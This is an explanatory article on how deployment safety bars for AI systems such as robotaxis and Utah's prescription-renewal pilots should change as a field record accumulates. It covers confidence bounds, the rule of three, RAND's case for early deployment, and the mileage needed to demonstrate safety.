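# How deployment performance bars should change as an operational track record builds

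## What a performance bar is, and what it means to relax one

A performance bar is the condition an AI system must meet before people may use it, or may use it more widely or with less supervision. It might be a maximum crash rate for a driverless car, or a minimum rate at which doctors agree with a medical AI's decisions. Regulators and companies set the first bar before launch, when they know least about how the system behaves in ordinary use. After launch, they gain a track record of the system's failures and how much it has been used. Someone then has to decide whether that record should change the bar.

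A robotaxi company whose cars have run for a year with a human safety driver and no serious crash might ask its regulator for permission to remove the driver. Nuro, a startup launching a robotaxi service with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, removed its safety driver in November 2026. *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nuro had tested the cars with an operator behind the wheel in the San Francisco Bay Area and Houston since December 2025. Before removing the operator, Nuro also ran the cars driverless on a closed course in Las Vegas, and in simulation. Employees will ride first and the public in early 2027, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026).

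"Relaxing the bar" could describe at least four ways of granting such a request. The regulator could tolerate more crashes per mile than before. It could keep the tolerated rate the same but accept a smaller safety margin in the measured results, because a year of driving has reduced the uncertainty. It could allow less human supervision, which is what the company asked for. Or it could let the company run more cars, or run them in harder places. Only the first requires anyone to change their mind about how much risk is acceptable. People often confuse the four, and distinguishing them takes a little statistical vocabulary.

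### The vocabulary

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure. Exposure is the amount of use the count covers, such as miles for a car or prescriptions for a medical AI. A fleet with two serious crashes in ten million miles has an observed rate of 0.2 per million miles. Its true rate is the rate it would settle at over a very long run under the same conditions. Nobody can see the true rate directly, and over a short record the observed rate can be much lower.

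Suppose a fleet has driven three million miles without a serious crash. Its observed rate is zero, but a fleet that averaged one serious crash per million miles would have about a 5% chance of matching that record. One serious crash per million miles is therefore the 95% upper confidence bound for this record, which means that at any higher true rate, a record this good would have less than a 5% chance of occurring.

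The bound does not mean there is a 95% probability that the fleet is safer than that. A probability of that kind requires prior confidence, which is the probability, judged before field use, that the system meets a stated failure rate. Engineers who have seen the simulations and the closed-course tests might put it at 80%. Field data then raise or lower that figure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a hypothetical assessor who must end up at least 95% confident that a software monitor's failure probability is below some bound. The longer the monitor runs without failing, the smaller the bound the assessor can accept with that confidence. A failure lowers the assessor's confidence.

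All of this assumes that the future resembles the past. Operating conditions are the places, users, weather, patients or tasks a system encounters, and how often it encounters each. Distribution shift is a change in operating conditions that makes past results a poorer guide to future ones. For example, Nuro's driverless tests began in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, four suburban cities with mild weather. A fleet with a record from those streets would face distribution shift if it started driving in snow. Regulators vary in how firmly they tie a bar to operating conditions. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that the EU's regulation on automated driving makes its acceptance criteria specific to the conditions the system is designed for, while the corresponding UN regulation does not.

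### The standard and the evidence for it

A risk standard is the highest true failure rate that a regulator or company will tolerate. A separate evidence requirement sets how good a test result or field record has to be before they believe the system meets that standard. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) separates the two into a maximum acceptable failure rate (say, one per hundred million miles) and the confidence (say, 95%) with which a developer must show that the car stays below it. Different people can be responsible for each. In *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for regulating high-risk AI, regulators choose the acceptable level of risk and developers have to supply the proof.

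A bar can become easier to pass while the standard behind it stays the same. Suppose the standard is one serious crash per million miles, and the regulator requires the 95% upper confidence bound on the crash rate to be no higher than that. If crashes occur independently and at a steady rate, a fleet with three million miles passes only if it has had no serious crashes. At ten million miles it can pass with up to four, an observed rate of 0.4 per million, and at a hundred million miles with up to 83, or 0.83 per million. The regulator accepts a higher observed rate as the miles accumulate, but the true rate it tolerates is still one per million. The margin between the two allows for uncertainty about the true rate, which shrinks as the fleet drives more.

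Raising the tolerated rate is a different kind of decision, and no amount of mileage can settle it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines how regulators in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries set limits on risk. Setting such a limit requires weighing harms against benefits, deciding how much the cost of reducing risk should count, and deciding how cautious to be when all of those figures are uncertain. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the tolerated yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and the country. Better accident data would not close that gap. Most regulators appear to have borrowed their limits from other industries or jurisdictions, and few have tried to value the activity's benefits systematically.

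The human benchmark is the failure rate of people doing the same work under comparable conditions. Both the UN and the EU regulations use human driving as their baseline. Data can show how often human drivers crash, but deciding whether a machine that only matches them is good enough requires a value judgment.

A track record can still inform the judgment, mostly by showing how large the benefits are. If an AI that renews prescriptions kept many more patients on their medicine, someone could reasonably argue for tolerating more errors. They should say openly, though, that they are arguing about what makes a fair exchange. Koessler and colleagues favor fixing limits in advance partly because companies have strong incentives to decide afterward that whatever risk they find is acceptable. That decision is easier to accept after a year without incidents.

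### Less review, more use

Utah is an example of reducing supervision in stages. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions there for about 190 common drugs, under a temporary waiver of state rules. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a licensed physician checks every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians check every renewal after the fact. After that, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) adds that the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" in one phase before the next begins.

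That schedule does not require Utah to accept a higher error rate. But reviewing doctors also catch mistakes. If the AI made a mistake in one renewal out of a hundred and doctors caught nine in ten of those mistakes, one renewal in a thousand would go wrong for a patient. Without the doctors, one in a hundred would, even though the AI had not changed. Review can therefore shrink under a fixed standard only if the AI meets that standard unaided, and the evidence must cover the AI's decisions before anyone corrects them. Checking every case first, as Utah does, produces such evidence.

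The measured bar can even rise as review decreases. Legion, a second company in the Utah program, renews psychiatric maintenance drugs such as antidepressants. According to a fact sheet from the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's AI must agree with physicians on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000 before the state moves to monthly random sampling. That allows at most four disagreements in the first batch and nine in the second.

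Doctronic's agreement lists agreement with physicians among its benchmarks but sets no pass mark for it. Its early results would have fallen short of Legion's pass mark. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. The figure rises to 97% when it includes cases where a second physician approved what the first had queried. After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase. The 91% is hard to judge because doctors also disagree with one another. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, describes reviewers as agreeing with the AI about as often as they agree among themselves. If so, a 98% bar might demand more agreement than two doctors would reach.

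Agreement rates also leave out problems that nobody has defined as failures. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot immediately. One of its reasons was that patients who keep refilling prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated or second-best treatment for months or years. A physician who checks a single renewal against the guidelines could approve it and miss that harm. The state declined to suspend the pilot, saying that a physician was still reviewing every refill.

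The most visible concession is often to allow more use. In July 2026, US regulators cleared Amazon's Zoox to charge for rides in cars without steering wheels, subject to state and local approval. *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (Funk, 2026) reports a limit of 2,500 such vehicles over two years while Zoox works to prove the technology safe. A regulator could later lift such a cap without allowing more crashes per mile.

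Extending a system to harder conditions needs more care than extending it to more cases. Doctronic left injectable drugs off its list for safety and hopes to add some, including diabetes medicines, once the system has proved itself. The same risk standard can apply to injectables, but much of the evidence can't carry over because the company earned its record on other drugs. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting, and state the conditions under which it holds. The paper's sample case allows for a set amount of improvement in the AI's capabilities after launch, beyond which the developer must write a new case.

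### Rate and total harm

A risk standard sets a rate of harm, so the total harm the public can expect grows with use even if the rate stays constant. A fleet that averages one serious crash per million miles will have about three in three million miles and about thirty in thirty million.

A standard's unit shows which quantity it limits. US aviation rules, as Koessler and colleagues cite them, limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to one per billion flight-hours, so the expected number of failures allowed grows with the amount of flying. Nuclear limits are set per reactor-year, so the total risk allowed grows with the number of reactors. A limit on a whole deployment caps the total, so it becomes stricter for each use as use grows. For example, the sample safety case from Buhl and colleagues treats risk as unacceptable if the system has a one-in-ten-million chance or more per year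 of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If use of a system at that limit grew tenfold and the chance of disaster in each use stayed the same, the yearly probability would also grow about tenfold, and the risk per use would have to fall to about a tenth to bring it back down.

The total number of errors can also rise as more systems are deployed, even if each is held to the same error rate. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports three further pilots that could eventually run without human review, and Utah's slides mention about 40 more proposals.

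A system can cause more harm while total harm falls. If human drivers on the same roads had two serious crashes per million miles, and robotaxi trips replaced theirs mile for mile, thirty million robotaxi miles would result in thirty serious crashes and prevent sixty. The net effect would be different if the robotaxi trips were extra travel or replaced bus rides.

### Relax, hold or tighten

A regulator can respond to a good record by relaxing the bar, holding it or tightening it. The reason to relax the margin, the review or the limits on use is that uncertainty has shrunk. The record is long enough, and comes from conditions similar enough to those ahead, to show that the system meets an unchanged standard. Relaxing the standard itself requires a different reason, such as that the benefits have proved larger than expected or that further safety costs too much.

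A bar may stay where it is because the track record is too short or comes from conditions that were too easy. It may also stay there as a matter of principle. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), which deals with safety arguments for automated vehicles, has developers define acceptance criteria, show that the vehicle meets them, and then maintain them by collecting field evidence and making sure that incidents do not breach them. On this view, a year without a breach is what the developer had already promised, so it is not a reason to relax the criteria.

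The most obvious reasons to tighten a bar are failures and a move into new conditions. Growth can also be a reason, if the aim is to limit total harm, and so can better engineering. British safety law and several industries require operators to keep certain risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them until the cost of reducing them further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Operators under that rule have to adopt a cheap new fix even if nothing has gone wrong.

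Near misses are another reason to tighten a bar, and a record that counts only disasters will not include them. The space shuttle Challenger's booster seals had shown damage on earlier flights that landed safely. *Affirmative safety* quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who wrote that the absence of a catastrophe so far was "no guarantee that it will not the next time". Utah has tightened its pilot slightly on fairly mild evidence. Its analysis of cases where doctors and Doctronic's AI disagreed suggested generally low levels of risk, but the state's list of changes to the pilot includes outside validation of the company's data and the removal of one drug.

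## How demanding the first bar should be

A regulator setting the first bar has only test results, the developer's own account and some idea of how often people fail at the same work. The debate over how much safety to demand on this evidence is most developed for driverless cars. Some people would set a strict bar first and relax it later. Others would admit the cars once they are a little better than human drivers, because delay leads to more deaths. A third group would start near the human level and raise the bar as the technology improves.

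### Starting strict

The case for a strict first bar is that uncertainty is greatest at launch and some mistakes are permanent. A regulator who wrongly keeps a safe car off the road can approve it after more tests, but can't undo the deaths caused by approving a dangerous one. Cars in a fleet also run much the same software, so one fault can cause crashes in many places before anyone finds it.

An early accident could also turn the public against the technology. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended the company's driverless permits within weeks, and General Motors later gave up on robotaxis. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) concludes from the case that robotaxis are very vulnerable to "freak" accidents, the kind a human driver would have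 avoided. It suggests either making the cars almost accident-free or drawing attention to serious crashes that a robotaxi would have prevented.

But a strict bar doesn't remove this danger. About 40,000 people a year die on US roads. Cars that were 90% safer than human drivers would still kill about 4,000 a year if they drove every mile, and some of those deaths would look like freak accidents. Competitors such as Zoox and Nuro have also made progress recently despite Cruise's failure. And when a car is refused, people keep dying in crashes that it would have avoided.

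### How much safer the public wants the cars to be

Public acceptance of driverless cars appears to depend on how their safety compares with a human driver's. DG Cities, a British consultancy, surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK in December 2024. Suraci, in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, reports that only 3.7% would use a driverless car slightly less safe than a competent and careful human driver. The share rose to 36.8% for an equally safe car, 56.5% for a slightly safer one, and about three in four for one that was "much safer".

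People appear less demanding when survey questions include numbers. In a second DG Cities survey, from February 2025, support for widespread introduction of self-driving cars almost doubled when the question specified a 10% cut in deaths and serious injuries rather than no change. TransportXtra's *Public has safety concerns over advanced driver assistance systems* reports that a cut of just 5% raised support from under half to nearly three-quarters. However, ASIS International's *Risks of the New Ride* describes an older Tianjin University study in which respondents wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as conventional ones.

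The difference probably arises partly because people find it easier to accept the cars on the road than to ride in one. Many people also misjudge how safe human driving is. In the DG Cities sample, 92% underestimated how many people are killed or seriously injured on UK roads each year. The average guess was 11,402, while the actual figure for 2023 was 29,711. Drivers also tend to overrate themselves. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2019 study in which most respondents rated their own driving above average. A car that beats the average driver may not sound like an improvement to them.

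Public support for a safety benchmark can change once people understand what it means. The UK Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, who were not a representative sample. Most found the average driver unacceptable as a benchmark. The share who thought "careful and competent" driving was a reasonable benchmark for driverless cars rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterward. Support grew once participants understood that the phrase meant a higher standard than average.

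Participants also recognized that they would demand much more proof before deployment than after it. One compared driverless cars with planes, which people trust because they have been around for so long. This supports requiring stronger evidence at launch than later, but it doesn't imply that people would tolerate more crashes later. Some participants feared that companies would impress everyone at first and then let standards slip.

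General unease about driverless cars is a poor guide to where the bar should be. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that 71% of US adults surveyed in February 2026 would be not too or not at all comfortable riding in one, but the question did not specify how safe the car would be. Experience may matter more. The TBD National Center, a transportation research center at the University of Texas, surveyed 8,567 Americans and found that those who had ridden in a driverless car were about three times as likely to feel comfortable riding alone. Some of that gap must exist because people who are already comfortable with driverless cars are more likely to try one.

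### The cost of waiting

In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US policy research institute, made the best-known case for introducing driverless cars early. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* compares allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer, across 500 possible futures. The early start saved more lives in nearly all of those futures over 15 years and in all of them over 30 years, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Waiting led to about the same number of deaths at best and more than half a million extra at worst.

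RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of these futures. In the first, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of US driving after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators require near-perfection, so sales don't begin until 2040. Buyers adopt the better cars faster, and 80% of driving is automated within 30 years, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

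*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) explains that users supply the model's assumptions, including how fast people adopt automated cars, how fast the cars improve, whether older cars can be upgraded and how much extra travel automated cars cause. The model calculates deaths from these assumptions but doesn't predict them, so it matters which assumptions the result depends on.

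A rough version of the calculation is enough to find out. Assume that 37,000 people would die each year without driverless cars, and that adoption and improvement both follow straight lines. Early launch then saves about 1.9 times as many lives as waiting, the same ratio as in RAND's two scenarios. Changing one assumption at a time gives these totals:

| Scenario | Lives saved by 2070 |
| --- | --- |
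| Launch in 2020 at 10% safer, reaching 90% safer by 2035 | 780,000 |
| The same, but starting 10% *more dangerous* than people | 770,000 |
| Launch in 2020 at 10% safer, with no improvement | 90,000 |
| Launch in 2040 at 90% safer | 400,000 |
| Launch in 2026 at 90% safer | 770,000 |

The cars' safety on the first day hardly matters because there are so few of them. Almost all the benefit comes later, when the cars are much safer and much more common. If the cars never improve, an early launch saves less than a quarter as many lives as waiting. The argument for launching early also fails if developers could get from 10% to 90% safer in about six years without selling any cars, because waiting would then lead to almost no additional deaths (last row).

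RAND considered that kind of progress implausible without widespread deployment, but the record since then makes it look less so. The UK Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) cites research by the robotaxi company Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers. Waymo had driven 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, a tiny fraction of the roughly three trillion miles Americans drive each year. The figure comes from one company in a few cities and covers injuries rather than deaths. But it suggests that a developer can learn a great deal from a fleet far smaller than RAND had in mind, at least about the places where that fleet drives.

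Suppose an early launch might provoke a backlash and a ban lasting until 2070, while a strict launch carries no such risk. By the same rough numbers, the early launch would still save more lives on average unless the chance of a ban were about one in two or higher. Kalra takes the risk seriously nonetheless, and told RAND that the right answer is probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect.

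A fair objection is that the people who take the risk now are not the people whose lives would be saved in 2060. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that RAND's argument relies on a "posited future situation" and raises the ethics of transferring risk between current and future users. If the first cars were more dangerous than human drivers, as in the second row of the table, some of the early victims would be pedestrians who never agreed to that trade-off. RAND's policy avoids this problem only if the cars are 10% safer at launch, and RAND acknowledges that nobody has an accepted way to check. RAND also discloses that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro when the report came out, and says that neither he nor the company influenced it.

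### Raising the bar over time

A regulator could also admit cars that are about as safe as human drivers and raise the bar later. FiveAI, a British self-driving developer, proposed this, with requirements "progressively tightened" to well above human safety. Better engineering can justify a higher bar even if nothing has gone wrong, and so can growth in total driving. If driverless cars crashed 20% less often per mile but were cheap enough to increase total driving by 25%, the number of crashes would stay the same.

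In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who specializes in automated vehicle safety, gives an example of how a fixed bar can fail. He imagines a fleet that drives as well as the average 18-year-old. Society tolerates 18-year-old drivers because there are relatively few of them and they mature. If such a fleet took over most of a city's driving and didn't improve, the roads could become more dangerous for years, even though no one could point to a specific defect that would justify a recall.

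But a promise to tighten the rules later is hard to keep, because once thousands of cars are on the road, a stricter rule threatens jobs and investments and inconveniences regular passengers. A developer who can't tell how strict the rules will become may also hesitate to invest. An earlier RAND study of test mileage called for regulations designed from the outset to evolve with the technology, which would at least give developers notice. The first rule could name the date or fleet size at which the next standard applies.

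The UK government considered a higher bar but decided not to propose one. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. In the consultation that closed in September 2026, the Department for Transport proposed setting the standard at that level. It argued that nobody had defined a higher standard in a measurable way, and that adding to international requirements would delay cars that might save lives. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence had thought the standard unambitious and feared that it would reduce public acceptance.

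### Evidence beyond a predicted crash rate

Choosing a number doesn't fully settle how demanding the bar is, because people mean different things by "safe enough". The UK's law reform bodies considered three standards before choosing one: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, and safer overall than the average driver. The third standard allows the car to cause some crashes that a careful person would avoid, provided it prevents more crashes of other kinds.

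RAND's *Safe Enough* (Blumenthal, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2020), which began with a 2019 request from Uber's self-driving division, examines approaches to establishing acceptable safety and how much each appeals to developers, the public and others. Blumenthal's *Approaches to Assessing + Communicating About AV Safety* describes the three main ones. Measurement means observing how the car performs in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads. A process-based approach looks at how the developer designed and tested the car. A threshold is a level the car must reach, such as the human crash rate. Blumenthal calls measurement the "gold standard but elusive", because new cars have too few crashes on record to count. A regulator who sets a threshold therefore needs another reason to believe that a new car meets it.

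Koopman would set several thresholds, and a driverless car would have to meet all of them. It would have to match human drivers on average harm, obey traffic rules, drive defensively and avoid shifting risk onto pedestrians or any other group. To explain why average harm isn't enough, he imagines in his essay that driverless cars cut US road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but every remaining victim is a child on a crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. The public would be right to object. Once a car passes on average harm, though, he wouldn't delay it to get a better average.

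Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, describe a circular problem at launch, when evidence is scarce. Only deployment can remove the uncertainty, but the uncertainty is too great to justify deployment. Testing can't solve this, because even 100 million miles of recorded driving would probably miss many dangers that each arise about once in 100 million miles. If there were 1,000 such dangers, the data would miss about 370 of them, and a car would encounter one of those 370 about once every 270,000 miles.

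Koopman and Wagner propose accepting less confidence at launch in exchange for stricter obligations afterward. The developer must still do as much testing as is practicable to show that it expects the car to be acceptably safe. It must also show that it followed sound engineering standards, for example by not training the software on the data reserved for testing it. After launch, it has to track near misses and other warning signs and fix their causes without waiting for deaths to accumulate. Finally, it needs a safety culture strong enough to make all this happen. Koopman and Wagner explicitly reject the argument that a developer can set low goals at launch because later updates will fix the bugs.

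This fits the rough calculation above, in which the lives saved depended far more on whether the cars improved than on how good they were at first. A regulator who admits cars early should therefore want good evidence that the developer can find and fix faults. But outsiders can't easily inspect a developer's culture and commitment, and Blumenthal notes that developers know the most about their own systems. Participants in the UK workshops distrusted information from manufacturers. Asked which evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, and 16 chose real-world safety outcomes. They would probably accept positive trust balance only if outside auditors had access to the near-miss data.

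### What early use is worth

Kalra has asked what would happen if regulators designed rules around the trade-off between taking risks and reducing uncertainty. Economists call the benefit of reducing uncertainty the value of information, meaning how much it improves later decisions on average. Early use can have this value even if the car doesn't improve.

Suppose human drivers have two serious crashes per million miles. Engineers think there is a 70% chance that a new system has only one, and a 30% chance that it has five. Its expected rate is therefore 2.2, which means 20 more serious crashes than human drivers would have over 100 million miles, so a regulator who had to decide at once whether to put it into service for that distance should refuse.

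A trial of two million miles changes the answer. It would cause 4.4 crashes on average, compared with 4 if humans drove the same distance. Suppose the regulator allows the other 98 million miles only if the trial produces four crashes or fewer. The safer version of the system would pass about 95% of the time, and the dangerous version about 3% of the time. On average, this plan prevents about 62 crashes, after subtracting the extra crashes from the trial and from occasionally approving the dangerous version.

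The benefit disappears if the result can't change the decision. A regulator who would expand the service regardless would again face the 20 extra crashes, while one who would never expand it would accept the 0.4 extra crashes without any benefit. A trial can also be too small. After 100,000 miles, the dangerous system would still have a 61% chance of a clean record, so a regulator who expanded only after a clean record would prevent only about nine crashes on average.

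The trial works in this example because serious crashes are common enough to count. If the versions differed only in the rate of a rare failure, once in 50 million miles for one and once in 500 million for the other, two million miles of driving would almost certainly look the same for both. The trial would then expose people to risk and leave the regulator almost exactly as uncertain as before.

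## How much failure-free operation is needed to support a claim

A trial of two million miles is too short to reveal a failure that happens once every 50 million miles. A short calculation gives the distance needed, and it works equally well for numbers of prescriptions, operations or flight hours.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at a true rate of r per use. Its chance of getting through n uses without failing is (1 − r)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is small, where e is about 2.718. The product rn is the average number of failures expected in n uses. The chance of a clean record is 37% when one failure is expected, 14% when two are expected, and 5% when three are expected.

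A clean record supports a claimed failure rate at 95% confidence once the system has run long enough that, at that rate, it should have failed about three times. The more precise figure is 2.996, the natural logarithm of 20. Supporting a failure rate of r takes about 3/r uses without a failure, and n uses without a failure give an upper confidence bound of about 3/n on the failure rate.

Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications. A hundred operations without a complication rule out only risks above 3%. Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that did not occur in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups. If none of the 3,000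 patients in a trial had a particular side effect, the upper limit on its risk is one in 1,000 overall, but if only 150 of them were over 80, the limit for that group is one in 50.

Under the rule, the first phase of Utah's prescription pilot can prove little about rare harm. If each of the first 250 patients had one renewal and none was seriously harmed, the record would rule out only rates of serious harm above 1.2%.

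The best-known use of the rule is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), where Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same fleet could show that its injury rate was no higher than the human rate after 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, which would take about two months.

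The distance depends on the confidence required. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for vehicle components, which would reduce the 275 million miles to 64 million, while 99% confidence would raise it to 423 million. A test can also allow for one death, but this would raise the 275 million miles to 435 million. The tester has to choose that longer test in advance, because extending a test whenever it fails gives a dangerous fleet extra chances to pass.

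These figures all assume a constant failure rate and independent failures. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) consider this an acceptable approximation in many practical cases, even though companies keep updating their cars. But shared software can make failures dependent. If a common fault caused serious crashes in batches of five, a fleet that averaged one serious crash per million miles would have a 55% chance of driving three million miles without any, compared with 5% if crashes were independent.

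### Showing that a system is better than people

The 275-million-mile test is the shortest available, and most fleets that are safer than human drivers would fail it. A fleet with 20% fewer deaths per mile would have only a 9% chance of driving that far without a death. A fleet with half the human death rate would have a 22% chance, and even a fleet with a tenth of the human rate would have only about a 75% chance. To recognize that a fleet is moderately safer, a regulator has to let it drive long enough to have some deaths and then count them.

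Estimating a death rate precisely takes much longer because death counts vary by chance. A fleet expected to have 100 deaths will often have 90 or 110, since the typical variation is about the square root of the expected number. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate to within 20%, at 95% confidence, would take 8.8 billion miles if the fleet had the human death rate. That is the distance over which 96 deaths would be expected. The margin of error on a count of x is about 1.96 times the square root of x, which is 20% of x when x is 96.

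Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers takes about 11 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the safer fleet about 99. The gap of 25 is roughly two and a half times the typical variation in the fleet's death count, so the fleet would pass a test at 95% confidence about 80% of the time. If a regulator accepted a 50% chance of such a fleet passing, five billion miles would be enough.

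The distance a fleet must drive to show that it is safer than human drivers depends heavily on how much safer it is. A fleet that was only 5% safer would have to drive 215 billion miles, while one with half the human death rate would need about 1.8 billion. Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as exactly known and constant, but it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

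### How the margin shrinks

A similar calculation gives the number of failures that a fixed standard allows, such as four serious crashes in ten million miles. Suppose a regulator tolerates a true rate of one failure per 1,000 uses and wants 95% confidence that the system does no worse. For a given amount of use, the regulator can calculate how likely a system with exactly that failure rate is to stay within each possible failure count. The largest count with a probability of 5% or less is the most the regulator can allow.

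If the expected number of failures is m, the chance of exactly k failures is exp(−m) × m^k / k!, where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (and 0! is 1). At 30,000 uses, m is 30. The chances of 0 to 20 failures add up to 3.5%, and including 21 raises this to 5.4%, so the system can have at most 20 failures. A shortcut for large counts is to subtract 1.645 times the square root of m from m. At 300,000 uses, that gives 300 − 28.5, or 271 failures after rounding down.

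| Uses | Expected failures at the limit | Most failures allowed | Highest observed rate allowed, per 1,000 | Chance of passing at half the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 22% |
| 30,000 | 30 | 20 | 0.67 | 92% |
| 300,000 | 300 | 271 | 0.90 | over 99.9% |

In every row, a system exactly at the limit fails the test at least about 95% of the time. The extra data mainly help systems that are well within the standard but not perfect. The last column shows that a system with half the tolerated failure rate would usually fail the shortest test through bad luck.

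The margin shrinks slowly because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of use. Between the last two rows, use increases tenfold and the margin falls by about two-thirds, from 33% of the limit to 10%.

A regulator who keeps demanding a clean record as use grows in effect tightens the standard. Zero failures in 30,000 uses is the test for a true failure rate of one in 10,000. If the regulator originally tolerated one failure in 1,000 uses, a system with half that rate would be expected to fail 15 times in 30,000 uses and would have almost no chance of passing.

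### Targets too low to test

Some targets are so strict that no practical amount of testing before launch could confirm them. For aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, the rule of three requires three billion hours without such a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the limit is reasonable, since at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in its 30-year lifetime. But the fleet would fly only about 100 million hours in that time, about a thirtieth of the hours needed.

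Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a flight-control program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A laboratory running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure, or 114 years if it ran 10,000 copies at once.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't avoid this problem. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later fix takes longer to find and improves the program less. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, testers of a military-style command and control system fixed the cause of each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, but total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated a similar trend for six experimental programs and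 estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Testing can go much faster when a system makes few decisions and a computer can replay them quickly. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, if each test took a tenth of a second, a program that received one input a day could meet the same flight-hour target after about 16 months of testing, while one that received ten inputs per second would need over a million years. An AI that renews prescriptions is closer to the program with one input a day. However, someone has to establish the correct answer for each test case, and the cases have to resemble the patients the system will be used for.

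Littlewood and Strigini calculate how long a system is likely to keep working, which confidence bounds don't show directly. They assume an observer who initially knows nothing about the system's failure rate. After any period without failure, this observer should give the system an even chance of lasting as long again. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of 10,000 more is one in eleven.

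Evidence from outside the test is of limited help. An observer who knew only that a developer's methods had produced sufficiently reliable software in ten projects out of ten should still see about an 8% chance that the next project would fall short. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Strigini's *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* gives an example in which strong confidence before launch reduces the required mileage to about a quarter of RAND's figure, but an aircraft-style target needs a reduction of several orders of magnitude.

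Engineers still find statistical testing worthwhile for less extreme reliability targets. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Counting lesser events instead

Minor crashes and near misses accumulate much faster than deaths, which makes them an appealing alternative to count. Suppose the standard is one severe crash per 100 million miles, and human drivers have 100 minor crashes for every severe one. If the same ratio held for driverless cars, a fleet could show that it met the standard by showing that it had no more than one minor crash per million miles. That would take three million miles without a minor crash, instead of 300 million without a severe one.

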